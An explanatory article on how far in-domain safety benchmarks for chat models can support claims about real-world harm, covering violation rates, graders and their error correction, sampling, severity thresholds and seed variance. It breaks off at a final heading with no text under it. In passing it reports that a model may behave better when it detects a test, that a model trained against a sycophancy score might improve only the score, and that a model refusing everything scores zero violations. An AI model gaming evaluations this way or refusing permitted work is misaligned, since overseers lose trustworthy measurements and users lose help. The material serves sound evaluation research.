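# Validity of in-domain safety benchmarks for chat models

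## In-domain safety benchmarks and what validity means

An in-domain safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts for testing whether a chat model's replies break a safety policy in one application, such as a health assistant or a shopping agent. The developer takes the prompts from that application or writes them for it. A general safety benchmark tests chat models on harmful requests that aren't tied to a particular application. The result of either kind is usually a violation rate, the share of tested replies that break the policy. If 12 out of 1,000 replies break it, the violation rate is 1.2%. Some developers instead publish the share of replies that don't break the policy. OpenAI long reported this as a score named "not_unsafe", which would be 0.988 in this example.

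Validity is the degree to which evidence supports the conclusion that someone draws from a score, so it depends on the conclusion as much as on the test. Developers publish these violation rates when they release a model, and readers may be tempted to use them to forecast how often users will get harmful replies. A rate of 1.2% may be poor evidence about next month's conversations, but good evidence that the new model handles a known set of prompts better than the old one did.

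### The parts of a safety test

A chat model is a language model, a program that generates text piece by piece, which its developer has trained further to answer messages in a conversation. The developer's safety policy states what the model must not write or do. Policies typically prohibit sexual content involving minors and instructions for violent crime, while other rules depend on the product. Developers publish documents with new models to report their safety tests. One of these, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), describes extra rules for a version of ChatGPT that operates a web browser for the user. That model should not gamble or move money between financial accounts. A violation is any reply or action that breaks the policy.

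A grader decides which replies are violations. The grader can be a person, but at the scale of most current tests it is a second language model following written instructions. The measured violation rate will be too high if the grader flags harmless replies and too low if it misses harmful ones.

A false refusal is a refusal of a request that the policy allows, such as a nurse's question about overdose thresholds in a product for clinicians. A model that refused every request would have a violation rate of zero, so a violation rate means little without some measure of false refusals beside it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones.

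Safety fine-tuning is further training that aims to reduce violations, and developers have three main ways of doing it. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example replies that people or other models wrote for difficult prompts. Preference training uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, with the better one labelled, and makes the model more likely to produce replies like the better one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a simple example of reinforcement learning. To reduce sycophancy, the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them, the company scored the model's replies in conversations that resembled real use and used the sycophancy score as the reward. Developers do safety fine-tuning in repeated rounds, in which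 they find bad replies, add training data against them, retrain the model and test it again.

Red-teaming is a deliberate search for harmful output, carried out by people or programs. It is external when the red-teamers are independent of the team that trained the model. Unlike a fixed set of prompts, a red-teamer can try something else after a refusal.

### Three sources of prompts

The most direct way to get in-domain prompts is to write them. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI built tests around the new product rules and reported that the model correctly refused 98.5% of tasks that invaded someone's privacy, 97.0% of disallowed financial activities such as gambling, and 89.0% of high-stakes financial activities such as account transfers. HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations, is a larger example from a single field. Its graders apply a separate rubric to each conversation,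 and the rubrics reward good medical communication as well as safety. GPT-5.4's score of 62.6%, reported in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), is therefore not the share of its replies that were safe.

Writing the prompts is the only method that a developer can use before the product has any users and that can include disasters too rare to appear in the logs. But the prompts cover only what their writers thought of, in the writers' phrasing and in proportions the writers chose.

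Production traffic, the conversations that real users have with a deployed model, supplies prompts that nobody had to invent. Evaluators can build a hard-case set from it by selecting conversations in which earlier models gave bad replies, then run new models on that set. The prompts keep the language of real users, including misspellings and long preambles, but the set does not represent typical traffic because it excludes ordinary conversations that went well.

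The remaining method is to sample production traffic at random, regardless of difficulty, which gives a representative sample. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. They pick user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with a model already in use, and cut each conversation off after the chosen message. The unreleased model then writes the next reply, and a grader labels it. Because the prompts appear in the same proportions as in real use, the share of violations among the new replies directly estimates prevalence, the share of all replies in real use that break the policy. This estimate also predicted changes in deployed behaviour better than OpenAI's hard-case set did.

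The study drew on about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. Williams and colleagues had to exclude users who had not allowed their data to be used for model improvement, temporary chats, business customers on the Enterprise plan, developers using the API, and any conversation with a file attached. The sample is random within the remaining traffic. If people behave differently when they upload a document or switch on a private mode, the estimate will not reflect it.

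### OpenAI's Production Benchmarks

The best-documented set of hard cases is OpenAI's Production Benchmarks, which the company introduced in July 2025 because an older test, the Standard Disallowed Content Evaluation, was no longer useful. The older test consisted of requests for content that OpenAI's policies forbid. ChatGPT agent scored 1.000 in six of the test's eight categories, and 0.996 and 0.988 in the other two, which both concern personal data. OpenAI called the test "relatively saturated" and said it would soon stop publishing it.

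A benchmark is saturated when it no longer separates the models that people want to compare. This often happens near the top of the scale, but it can also happen below a perfect score when the leading models have similar scores, as Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) point out in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies. They cite an analysis of sixty widely used benchmarks that found high or very high saturation in 29.

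In OpenAI's own tests, ChatGPT agent and the earlier model o3 performed at parity on the standard set, but on the newer Production Benchmarks ChatGPT agent scored 0.803 for threatening harassment and o3 scored 0.672. The harassment score was ChatGPT agent's lowest on the new set, and its highest was 0.989, for extremism. For sexual content involving minors, the same model scored a perfect 1.000 on the standard set and 0.854 on the Production Benchmarks. The perfect score therefore did not mean that such content no longer occurred, and the standard set alone could not have revealed this.

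The newer set is harder for two reasons. Its conversations are multi-turn, meaning that several messages and replies come before the reply that the grader judges, so a user can approach a forbidden request gradually. OpenAI also built the set around cases that its existing models were handling badly. In 2025 the company called the conversations "representative of production data", while adding that the set was more challenging by design. By March 2026 it had narrowed this description to "challenging examples from production data" and added a warning: "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic."

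In March 2026, with GPT-5.4, OpenAI began to publish an estimate of how often violations occur in representative traffic, alongside its scores on hard cases. For the next model, GPT-5.5, the two measures were far apart. GPT-5.5 scored 0.822 on the hard cases in the harassment category, a violation rate of 17.8%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) also reports an estimate that graders would mark about 0.056% of turns as potential harassment violations in conversations broadly representative of recent traffic. The hard-case rate is more than three hundred times the traffic estimate. OpenAI warns that its method for estimating the traffic rate is experimental and sometimes substantially biased, but no plausible bias would account for a gap that large.

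The same figures show why a developer would use a hard-case set. At a prevalence of 0.056%, a random sample of 1,000 turns would contain about half a violation on average, and more often than not it would contain none. Telling two good models apart by random sampling therefore takes an enormous sample. A few hundred conversations that earlier models got wrong are enough to do it, but the resulting score doesn't directly measure how often violations occur in ordinary use.

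Hard-case sets also saturate. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 all scored 1.000 for extremism in the table OpenAI published with GPT-5.5, although GPT-5.5 itself scored 0.925. Comparing scores over long periods is also risky. By September 2026 OpenAI had renamed the metric "safe completion rate", and it cautioned that scores from earlier system cards are generally not comparable with the latest ones because its policies, graders and datasets keep changing.

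### Kinds of validity, and reliability

The terms for judging such tests come from psychology, where researchers have long had to measure things they cannot observe directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies these terms to language models. Three of them matter most here.

A test has content validity if its items cover all the important aspects of what it tests. For example, if distressed teenagers use a homework helper, a benchmark for it that has 500 prompts about cheating but none about self-harm lacks content validity.

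Construct validity, which includes the other two kinds, is the degree to which a score is evidence about the phenomenon the benchmark is supposed to measure. A grader that flags every reply naming a drug measures the topic of the conversation, and would fail a pharmacist's assistant even when its replies were appropriate. In a real case, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 for hate on the Production Benchmarks, against 0.943 for its predecessor. OpenAI traced the drop to requests to translate text containing disallowed content, which its policies allow, so the lower score did not reflect a matching rise in hateful output.

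A safety benchmark has predictive validity if its results predict how models behave with real users. If one chat model has a lower violation rate than another on the benchmark but a higher one among real users, the benchmark lacks predictive validity for that comparison. The sycophancy work on GPT-5 allows a rough check. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell 64%, from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early trials on real traffic, OpenAI found that the prevalence of sycophancy had fallen by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. This is reassuring, particularly because OpenAI had trained the model against a sycophancy score, which might have improved little except the score. However, the evidence covers only one behaviour and one pair of models.

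Reliability differs from validity. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives about the same result. If a developer runs the same prompts through the same model and grader twice and gets violation rates of 1.2% and 1.3%, the test is reliable, but it may still be counting the wrong thing. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) provides an extreme example. The study tested every combination of prompts and graders from five general safety benchmarks on 13 open models. Replies to the ForbiddenQuestions prompts were 97% unsafe under that benchmark's own grader, which counts nearly any answer to a forbidden question as a violation. Under the JailbreakBench grader, which looks for specific harmful details, about 12% of the same replies were unsafe. The ForbiddenQuestions grader is consistent enough, since it also returned rates near the ceiling on the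 other benchmarks' prompts, but it doesn't measure how often models give dangerous details.

Evidence about a grader can bear on its reliability or its validity. OpenAI had people independently assess the same claims as a grader that looks for factual errors, and found that they agreed with the grader 75% of the time. That agreement is mostly evidence of reliability. The evidence about validity came when OpenAI inspected the disagreements by hand and concluded that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did.

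Khan and Hadfield-Menell also tried a standard test of construct validity that psychologists devised in the 1950s. If "fraud" names one real trait of chat models, two benchmarks should rank the models similarly on fraud, and those two rankings should match more closely than the rankings for fraud and unrelated harms within a single benchmark. This held in only four of the ten harm categories they examined. The benchmarks ranked models similarly on concrete harms such as fraud and adult content, but not on privacy, political campaigning or hate, even though all five benchmarks took their categories from the usage policies of major AI providers. The analysis is exploratory because it covers only 13 models, as Khan and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge, but it is a reason not to assume that two benchmarks measure the same thing because they share a label.

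### How well benchmark papers support their claims

Bean and colleagues examined how often benchmark makers attend to any of this. They started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 in the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model screened those down to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read the 522 and kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially modified benchmark. For each benchmark, the reviewers answered a fixed list of questions about what it was meant to measure, where its items came from, how it scored answers and what its makers claimed.

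Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. Most (78.2%) defined their target, but nearly half of those definitions were of contested concepts. Bean and colleagues name alignment benchmarks, with targets such as "harmlessness", as frequent examples. Only 17.1% of the articles used random sampling for at least some of their items, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These comparisons need such estimates or tests especially when violations are few. Twelve violations in 1,000 replies are compatible with an underlying rate from about 0.7% to 2.1%, so a model with 17 violations in 1,000 has not clearly done worse.

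These percentages describe published academic benchmarks of all kinds, most of which have nothing to do with safety. The review could not cover tests that companies build and report outside the conferences, such as the Production Benchmarks. Its reviewers also did not always agree. On a random sample of 46 papers that two people coded, agreement beyond chance averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect. The broad finding is still hard to dismiss, because a separate review of 210 safety benchmarks found similar problems. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) find technical and conceptual shortcomings throughout that literature. They call for better probabilistic metrics and for using measurement theory to connect scores with the world.

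### From a low score to a claim about harm

Developers and their readers would like to infer from a model's low violation rate on the in-domain benchmark that it will seldom produce harmful output in the application. That inference requires five additional premises.

1. The grader counts what the policy forbids.
2. The prompts cover the harms that the application can produce.
3. Test conditions and frequencies match those of deployment.
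4. The developer has not fitted the model to the test.
5. The benchmark covers users who deliberately seek harmful output, or the claim excludes them.

The premises correspond to the ways a violation rate can differ from prevalence. A violation rate averages the grader's verdicts over the benchmark's prompts, while prevalence averages actual policy violations over everything users send. A violation rate can be used to estimate prevalence only if the grader's verdicts reflect the policy (premise 1) and the prompts represent the traffic in kind (premise 2) and in proportion (premise 3). The model's behaviour on those prompts must also resemble its behaviour on new ones (premise 4). The last premise specifies whose traffic the claim covers.

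The violation rate a benchmark measures depends heavily on its proportion of difficult conversations. Suppose that one conversation in a hundred is difficult, and that a model breaks the policy in 20% of the difficult conversations and in 0.01% of the rest. The prevalence of violations is then about 0.21%. Even with a flawless grader, the same model's measured rate would be about 20% on a set of hard cases and 0.01% on a set of easy prompts.

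Premise 3 also covers test conditions. OpenAI runs its Production Benchmarks on the model alone, without the separate safeguards used in the product, so users may see fewer violations than the model produces in the test. The test may also understate violations if a model detects that it is being tested and behaves better than usual. Williams and colleagues give this as one of their reasons for testing on real conversations.

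These cases suggest that a false premise can make a model look either safer or less safe than it is. A set of hard cases violates premise 3 and overstates prevalence, so a developer who misreads it will be too pessimistic. When the prompts omit a whole category of harm, premise 2 fails and the benchmark understates the problem, but the score gives no sign of this.

Premise 4 fails when a model overfits to the benchmark, meaning that its score improves more than its behaviour on new prompts of the same kind. Developers usually guard against this with a held-out set, which consists of test prompts kept from everyone who trains or selects the model. In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI acknowledges the risk for two tests of malicious instructions hidden in material that the model reads. It says that the test items come from the same data as the training examples, so the results do not represent the model's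 ability to withstand new attacks.

A developer can satisfy premise 5 either by testing against people who try to get harmful output, including those who adapt their requests after each refusal, or by limiting the claim to users who don't try. The narrower claim might be reasonable for a homework helper if the worst a determined student can extract is an essay, but it would be a strange choice for a model that can explain how to culture a pathogen.

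## What a violation rate counts

Before grading, a developer has to decide whether to count replies, conversations or users; how serious a breach must be to count; how randomly the model writes; and whether to leave the product's filters on. Each choice can change the published rate even if the model stays the same. Premise 1, that the grader counts what the policy forbids, therefore depends on these choices as well as on the grader's accuracy.

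### Replies, conversations and users

A violation rate per conversation is usually higher than a rate per reply, because a single violating reply makes the whole conversation count as a violation. If every reply had an independent 0.1% chance of breaking the policy, about 2% of 20-reply conversations would contain a violation, and a user who received 1,000 replies in a year would have a 63% chance of seeing at least one. Real violations probably cluster in a small number of difficult conversations, so the true rates per conversation and per user would be lower than these figures, but the rate per reply is not enough to calculate how much lower.

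OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports rates for the same problem using several denominators. It estimates the shares of users and messages that show signs of mental distress. It also gives the share of replies from an updated GPT-5 that complied with OpenAI's description of good behaviour in tests on more than 1,000 hard conversations per topic.

| Topic | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Compliance on hard conversations, before and after the update | Estimated fall in non-compliant replies in production |
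|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 27%, 92% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 0.05% | 77%, 91% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 50%, 97% | 80% |

The shares of users and messages measure how often people may be in distress, regardless of how well ChatGPT answered them. The compliance rate measures the quality of replies, but only in conversations that OpenAI chose for their difficulty. The two therefore can't be multiplied to conclude that 9% of the 0.15% of users who show signs of suicidal intent get a bad reply. A non-compliant reply also isn't necessarily dangerous, because OpenAI counts every reply that falls short of full compliance.

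OpenAI gave only the relative change for production traffic, and it did not always match the change on the hard conversations. The share of non-compliant replies about psychosis and mania fell from 73% to 8% on the hard conversations, a relative drop of 89%, compared with an estimated 65% in production. For suicide and self-harm, the drops were close, at 61% on the hard conversations and 65% in production.

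Whatever the unit of counting, a grader may need to read more than one reply. OpenAI has noted that signs of risk can be spread across messages or buried in ordinary conversations. A question about the height of a bridge, harmless by itself, may be alarming from someone who wrote about despair an hour earlier. A grader who sees only the last exchange will pass a reply that the policy forbids.

### The severity threshold

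A policy may forbid any sexual content or only explicit content, and the violation rate changes accordingly. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) provides data that lets a reader count violations at different severity thresholds. Trained annotators at Microsoft wrote 1,250 prompts covering sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm at several levels of severity. GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 answered each prompt with content filtering turned off, and annotators rated the replies as safe, low, medium or high in severity.

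If every reply rated above "safe" counts as a violation, the rate is 11.3% (141 replies). If only medium and high ratings count, it is 3.7% (46 replies), and if only high ratings count, it is 0.6% (7 replies). The strictest definition gives a rate about twenty times that of the most lenient, from the same replies and human ratings. None of these rates describes ordinary traffic, because the annotators wrote the prompts to cover the scale.

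Many benchmarks instead record whether the model fulfilled a harmful request, which can hide large differences in severity. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins et al., 2025) describes a request for insults to use against a relative at dinner. One model replied with a mild remark about the economy, and another wrote a list of crude insults. The benchmark's grader marked both as fulfilling the request, although a separate tool that scores toxicity from 0 to 1 gave them 0.04 and 0.90.

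A violation rate also depends on whether harmful instructions have to work to count. The annotators for *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of automated graders, counted a reply as harmful if it showed intent to comply, even if the code would not run or the instructions would fail. This rule is reasonable for studying whether safety training holds, but a developer whose policy forbids only usable instructions would get a lower rate from the same replies.

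### Temperature and random seeds

A chat model picks each piece of text partly at random. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is. At zero the model always picks the most likely next piece, and at higher values its choices vary more. A random seed is a number that fixes the random choices, so running a test with a new seed draws a new sample of responses.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how often a reply's safety label changes when a model answers the same request again. Larsen gave 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. A grader labelled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label across the 20 runs. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of requests whose label changed between seeds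 rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1.

Some of this instability comes from the grader. With a different grader, the share of requests whose labels changed rose from 27% to 32% for Llama 3.1 8B. Instability was also concentrated in requests where it is unclear what the model should do. Of 112 copyright requests, 89% were unstable by Larsen's stricter criterion, while none of the 15 self-harm requests were.

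Changes on individual prompts partly cancel out in an average, so the overall violation rate may still be reliable, but a single run is a poor way to find out which prompts the model fails. If a model gives a dangerous reply to some request one time in ten, nine out of ten single-run tests will record that request as safe, although a thousand users who send it will get about a hundred dangerous replies. It also isn't obvious whether a higher temperature makes violations more or less common. Full compliance in Larsen's tests was lowest at temperature 1, possibly because the replies had become less coherent. The safest course is to test at the product's temperature.

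Training adds more randomness. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two ordinary question-and-answer datasets with the safety-related questions removed. They repeated each training run with five random seeds and saved a checkpoint, a copy of the model, after each of five passes through the data. A further experiment, in which a model learned from its own answers, brought the total to 150 checkpoints. Each checkpoint responded to the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench, a general safety benchmark, and the benchmark's grader decided which requests the model had fulfilled.

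In the most extreme case, Llama trained for four passes on one dataset fulfilled 73% or 82% of the requests, depending only on the seed. All five versions answered the same prompts, so the choice of prompts can't explain the gap. If a developer trained one model with each of two methods and got these two scores, the nine-point difference would not be evidence that either method was safer. When a developer releases the best-scoring of several checkpoints, its score may be partly due to chance.

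Repeated tests of a single checkpoint also gave different scores at temperature 0.7, and the scores varied more for the fine-tuned models than for the originals. When asked to insult Asian students, one model scolded the user in one run and produced a xenophobic attack in another. The average score for the Llama models was higher at temperature 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges overlapped so much that a researcher who ran only one seed could have concluded the opposite. Temperature made no discernible difference for Mistral.

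The study's main result held across all this variation. Training on either dataset substantially raised the share of harmful requests that both models fulfilled. Both models were small and fulfilled most of the requests after fine-tuning, so the nine-point spread may not carry over to a commercial model with a violation rate near zero. But at such low rates, a much smaller spread could reverse a comparison.

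### The model alone or the whole product

The safeguards that OpenAI leaves out of its Production Benchmarks can be extensive. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that monitor the model in sensitive domains and can stop an answer while the model is writing it. Other systems scan certain conversations and block unsafe output. The same document forecasts about 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 conversation turns for GPT-5.6 Sol, counting what the model writes whether or not a safeguard would block it. If the safeguards blocked 90% of those violations, users would see fewer than one per 100,000 turns.

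Which rate to use depends on the claim. The rate for the whole product better reflects the harm users experience. The rate for the model alone is better evidence about whether safety fine-tuning worked, and it remains relevant if a customer runs the model without the same filters.

The share of harmful replies a filter can catch also depends on whether it reads prompts or replies. In the data from Hu and colleagues, 32 of the 141 harmful replies answered prompts that annotators had rated safe in every category. Even a perfect filter that read only users' prompts would have missed these 32, or 23% of the harmful replies. Of the 32, 29 were low in severity and 3 were medium.

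Outside testers may not know whether they are testing a model alone or a model with the provider's moderation added. When Fraser and colleagues repeated part of their experiment on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuning lowered the share of requests the model fulfilled instead of raising it. They suspected that OpenAI was applying extra moderation during the fine-tuning or afterwards, but could not separate its effect from that of the training. Partway through, OpenAI flagged their account for political campaigning, almost certainly because of the benchmark's prompts on political beliefs, and they had to drop ten of the 440 questions.

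### What zero violations can rule out

Suppose that a developer draws 1,000 conversations at random from production traffic and a perfect grader finds no violations. If the true rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^1000. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

Zero violations in n independent cases leaves an upper bound of about 3/n on the violation rate, which here is 3 in 1,000. A product with 10 million conversations a day could therefore get a perfect score on the test and still have up to 30,000 conversations a day that contain a violation.

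The bound is an upper limit rather than an estimate, so the true number may be far smaller. At the rate that OpenAI forecasts for harassment, 10 million conversation turns would contain about 860 violations. The developer would need about 300,000 cases without a violation to bring the upper bound down to 1 in 100,000.

Running the same 1,000 prompts 300 times would reduce the uncertainty about those prompts, but not about the rest of the traffic. The calculation also requires a random sample of traffic, which most in-domain benchmarks are not. If experts wrote the 1,000 prompts, finding no violations puts no statistical limit on the rate in production, because the prompts are not a sample of what users send.

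A grader that misses violations weakens the bound further. If it catches only half of them, zero flagged conversations is compatible with up to 60,000 violations a day in this example, twice as many as with a perfect grader.

### Grader error at low rates

Two numbers describe a grader's accuracy. Sensitivity (s) is the share of real violations that it flags, and specificity (c) is the share of acceptable replies that it passes. If the true violation rate is p, the grader will report the rate

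q = s·p + (1 − c)(1 − p)

The first term is the violations the grader catches, and the second is its false alarms. A grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.99 would be impressive. If the true violation rate is 0.5%, then 500 out of 100,000 replies break the policy, and this grader flags 450 of them. It also flags 1% of the 99,500 acceptable replies, which adds 995 false alarms. The reported rate is about 1.4%, nearly three times the true rate, and about two thirds of the flagged replies are acceptable.

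False alarms outnumber correct flags because acceptable replies are so much more common than violations. OpenAI compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

Real graders can do much worse than the one in the example. Hu and colleagues had GPT-5 grade their 1,250 replies in each of the four harm categories, for 5,000 decisions in total. By the human ratings, 2.9% of the decisions should have been "harmful". The grader correctly flagged 70 of these, missed 76 and raised 233 false alarms, so the violation rate based on its decisions would have been 6.1%. Many of the errors involved educational or explanatory replies, or alarming words in harmless contexts. The grader's accuracy was 93.4%, lower than the 97.1% a program would have scored by marking every reply safe.

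Anyone who knows the grader's sensitivity and specificity can solve the equation for the true rate:

p = (q + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes it for model graders, with s and c estimated from a calibration set of replies whose correct labels are known. In the worked example, the formula corrects the reported 1.4% to 0.5%.

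The formula fails when s + c = 1. A grader that flags 10% of harmful replies and 10% of harmless ones will report 10% whatever the model does, so its reports contain no information about p. When s + c is just above 1, the formula divides by a number close to zero, which magnifies every error in the inputs. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends that evaluators publish s + c − 1, known as Youden's J, so that readers can see how close the grader is to being useless.

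When the violation rate is low, the corrected rate depends heavily on the grader's exact specificity, even if the grader is good. If the developer in the example believed that the specificity was 0.995 instead of 0.99, the corrected rate would be about 1.1%, twice the true rate. At 0.985, it would be slightly negative, which is impossible. To estimate a specificity of 0.99 to within half a percentage point, people would have to check about 1,500 acceptable replies, and even that estimate would be too imprecise here.

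Developers also go wrong when they use a grader's error rates on one model's replies to correct the results for another. Fiedler tested this with answers to biology exam questions by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the grader, J was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. Using one model's calibration for both could give a confident result in favour of the worse model. In simulations with a large enough difference in J, the corrected comparison was less accurate than the uncorrected one.

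Fiedler's case concerns exam answers, but the same algebra applies to safety. Safety fine-tuning often changes the style of a model's replies, for example by adding warnings and caveats, and a grader may make different errors on the new style. A developer who corrects the scores of the old and new models therefore needs human labels for replies from both.

### How reliable model graders are

Raw agreement between graders can be misleading when nearly all replies are safe. If two graders each mark a random 95% of replies safe, they will agree about 90% of the time. Researchers therefore use measures such as Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, which equal 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

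Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six language models grade the same replies. On 56 requests about violence, crime and similar topics, the six agreed 92% of the time on whether a reply was safe, with an alpha (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.60. On 300 requests for automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance, they agreed 74% of the time, but alpha was −0.04, slightly worse than chance.

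The researchers point out that alpha can be unfairly low when one label dominates. But the graders also disagreed on substance, with Claude Haiku 4.5 marking most of the regulated advice unsafe on the ground that a language model should not give it, while the other graders generally passed it. The graders had to judge whether each reply was safe, and their instructions didn't specify whether a language model may give such advice, so each grader in effect applied its own policy. Grading could probably be more consistent for a financial-advice product with a written policy, but a developer in such a field still has more reason to check its grader than one that tests for bomb-making instructions.

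The wording of a reply can also affect its grade. One of the six graders, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marked an English reply safe but marked its Hindi translation unsafe for lacking warnings, although the English reply lacked them too.

Studies of mental-health conversations give mixed results on the reliability of model graders. For *MHSafeEval* (2026), two experts judged whether 100 dialogues between clients and simulated counsellors were harmful. A model grader agreed with the experts between 78% and 87% of the time, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), which validates an open-source test called VERA-MH, reports more encouraging results on consistency. Agreement among four model graders was 0.78, and each grader's consistency across five runs was 0.92 or higher. When the GPT-4o grader and clinicians disagreed, it was most often because the grader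 rated a reply as potentially very harmful and the clinicians considered it best practice. Errors of this kind inflate the measured violation rate most when the true rate is low.

*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) examined replies to users who show signs of psychosis, using criteria developed with clinicians. Human raters agreed substantially with one another. A single model grader looked viable when compared with the human consensus and slightly outperformed a panel of models. The evidence is preliminary because the prompts did not come from real users and the raters were not domain experts.

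Experts may not provide a firm standard either. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 replies with a shared rubric. Their reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across eight factors, below the 0.40 that researchers usually consider the minimum, and they disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Each had a coherent clinical philosophy, for example about how directive a reply should be. OpenAI's clinicians agreed about a reply 71% to 77% of the time. The Rogan–Gladen formula corrects a grader's rate towards the human labels, so when the humans disagree, the corrected rate depends on whose labels the developer used. No statistical method can settle whose labels to use, so the developer has to write a more specific policy or publish a separate rate for each reasonable reading of the current one.

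Graders have particular difficulty with replies to adversarial attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compared several specialised graders with more than 6,000 human labels on such replies and found accuracy close to chance. Averaging the graders did not help much, and on some requests they were almost unanimous but wrong. However, the study used only replies that another automated grader had already flagged as harmful, which left out most obvious refusals. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) found that prompted model graders are good at distinguishing refusals from harmful replies, so a grader's accuracy over an entire benchmark is probably higher than the near-chance result suggests.

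### Changing the benchmark or the grader

Grader errors can distort comparisons between models because they do not raise or lower every model's score equally, as Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models on five harmless datasets, including grade-school mathematics, science questions and general instructions. They tested checkpoints from every stage of training on 1,840 harmful requests from four benchmark sets. Llama Guard 3 judged whether each reply was harmful. For the models trained on general instructions, they also used the SORRY-Bench grader, which judges whether the model fulfilled the request.

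After training on the mathematics problems, Llama 8B looked clearly safer than the original model on the SORRY-Bench prompts but less safe on a set of harmful requests from BeaverTails, another benchmark. The model and the grader were the same both times, so whether training appeared to make the model safer or less safe depended on which prompts were used.

Changing the grader could have the same effect. As Llama 1B was trained on general instructions, Llama Guard flagged fewer of its replies as harmful, while the SORRY-Bench grader marked more requests as fulfilled. Both results can be right, because a model may answer a dangerous question with general information and a warning, which the SORRY-Bench grader may count as fulfilling the request and Llama Guard may count as safe. Before choosing a grader, a developer needs to decide whether the policy forbids harmful replies or any compliance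 with a dangerous request.

### A model that refuses everything and a model that makes no sense

A model that refuses every request never writes forbidden content, so its violation rate of zero is accurate, but it isn't evidence of good judgement. In some applications, a bare refusal is itself a failure. For example, OpenAI trains ChatGPT to direct suicidal users to crisis helplines, so a reply that only declined to talk would not meet OpenAI's standard.

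Measuring relevance or counting false refusals can expose a model that lowers its violation rate by refusing more. Annotators for Hu and colleagues rated how relevant each reply was to its prompt and gave generic refusals the lowest rating. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol both in handling unsafe requests and in avoiding unnecessary refusals, and a model could not achieve both by refusing more.

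The grader may also fail to recognise that an incoherent model's replies are meaningless. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues trained Qwen 4B on multiple-choice science questions whose answers were single letters. Its accuracy on those questions rose from 78% to 87%, but it began to answer harmful requests with single letters too. Llama Guard flagged many of these as unsafe, and the measured rate of harmful replies rose from 27% to 49%. *HarmMetric Eval* similarly found that other graders overrated the harm of replies that promised instructions and then gave none.

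A perfect grader would have marked the single-letter responses safe, but the resulting near-zero violation rate would also have been misleading. The model would have looked safe only because it had lost the ability to answer, and it could become dangerous again if further training restored that ability.

The same error can make a safety method look better than it is. SafeLoRA adjusts fine-tuning's changes to a model so that they interfere less with its earlier safety training. For the Qwen 4B model trained on science questions, it reduced the measured rate of harmful replies from 49% to 4.5%. It also made the replies more coherent, so part of that drop may be because Llama Guard was no longer classifying stray letters.

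Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues recommend measuring coherence alongside safety. They used perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under another language model and tends to be high for nonsense. They also suggest rewriting safety prompts in the format that the application uses. For example, a model that only answers multiple-choice questions can't write instructions for a weapon, but it can pick the dangerous option from a list.

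## Which harms an application's own prompts cover

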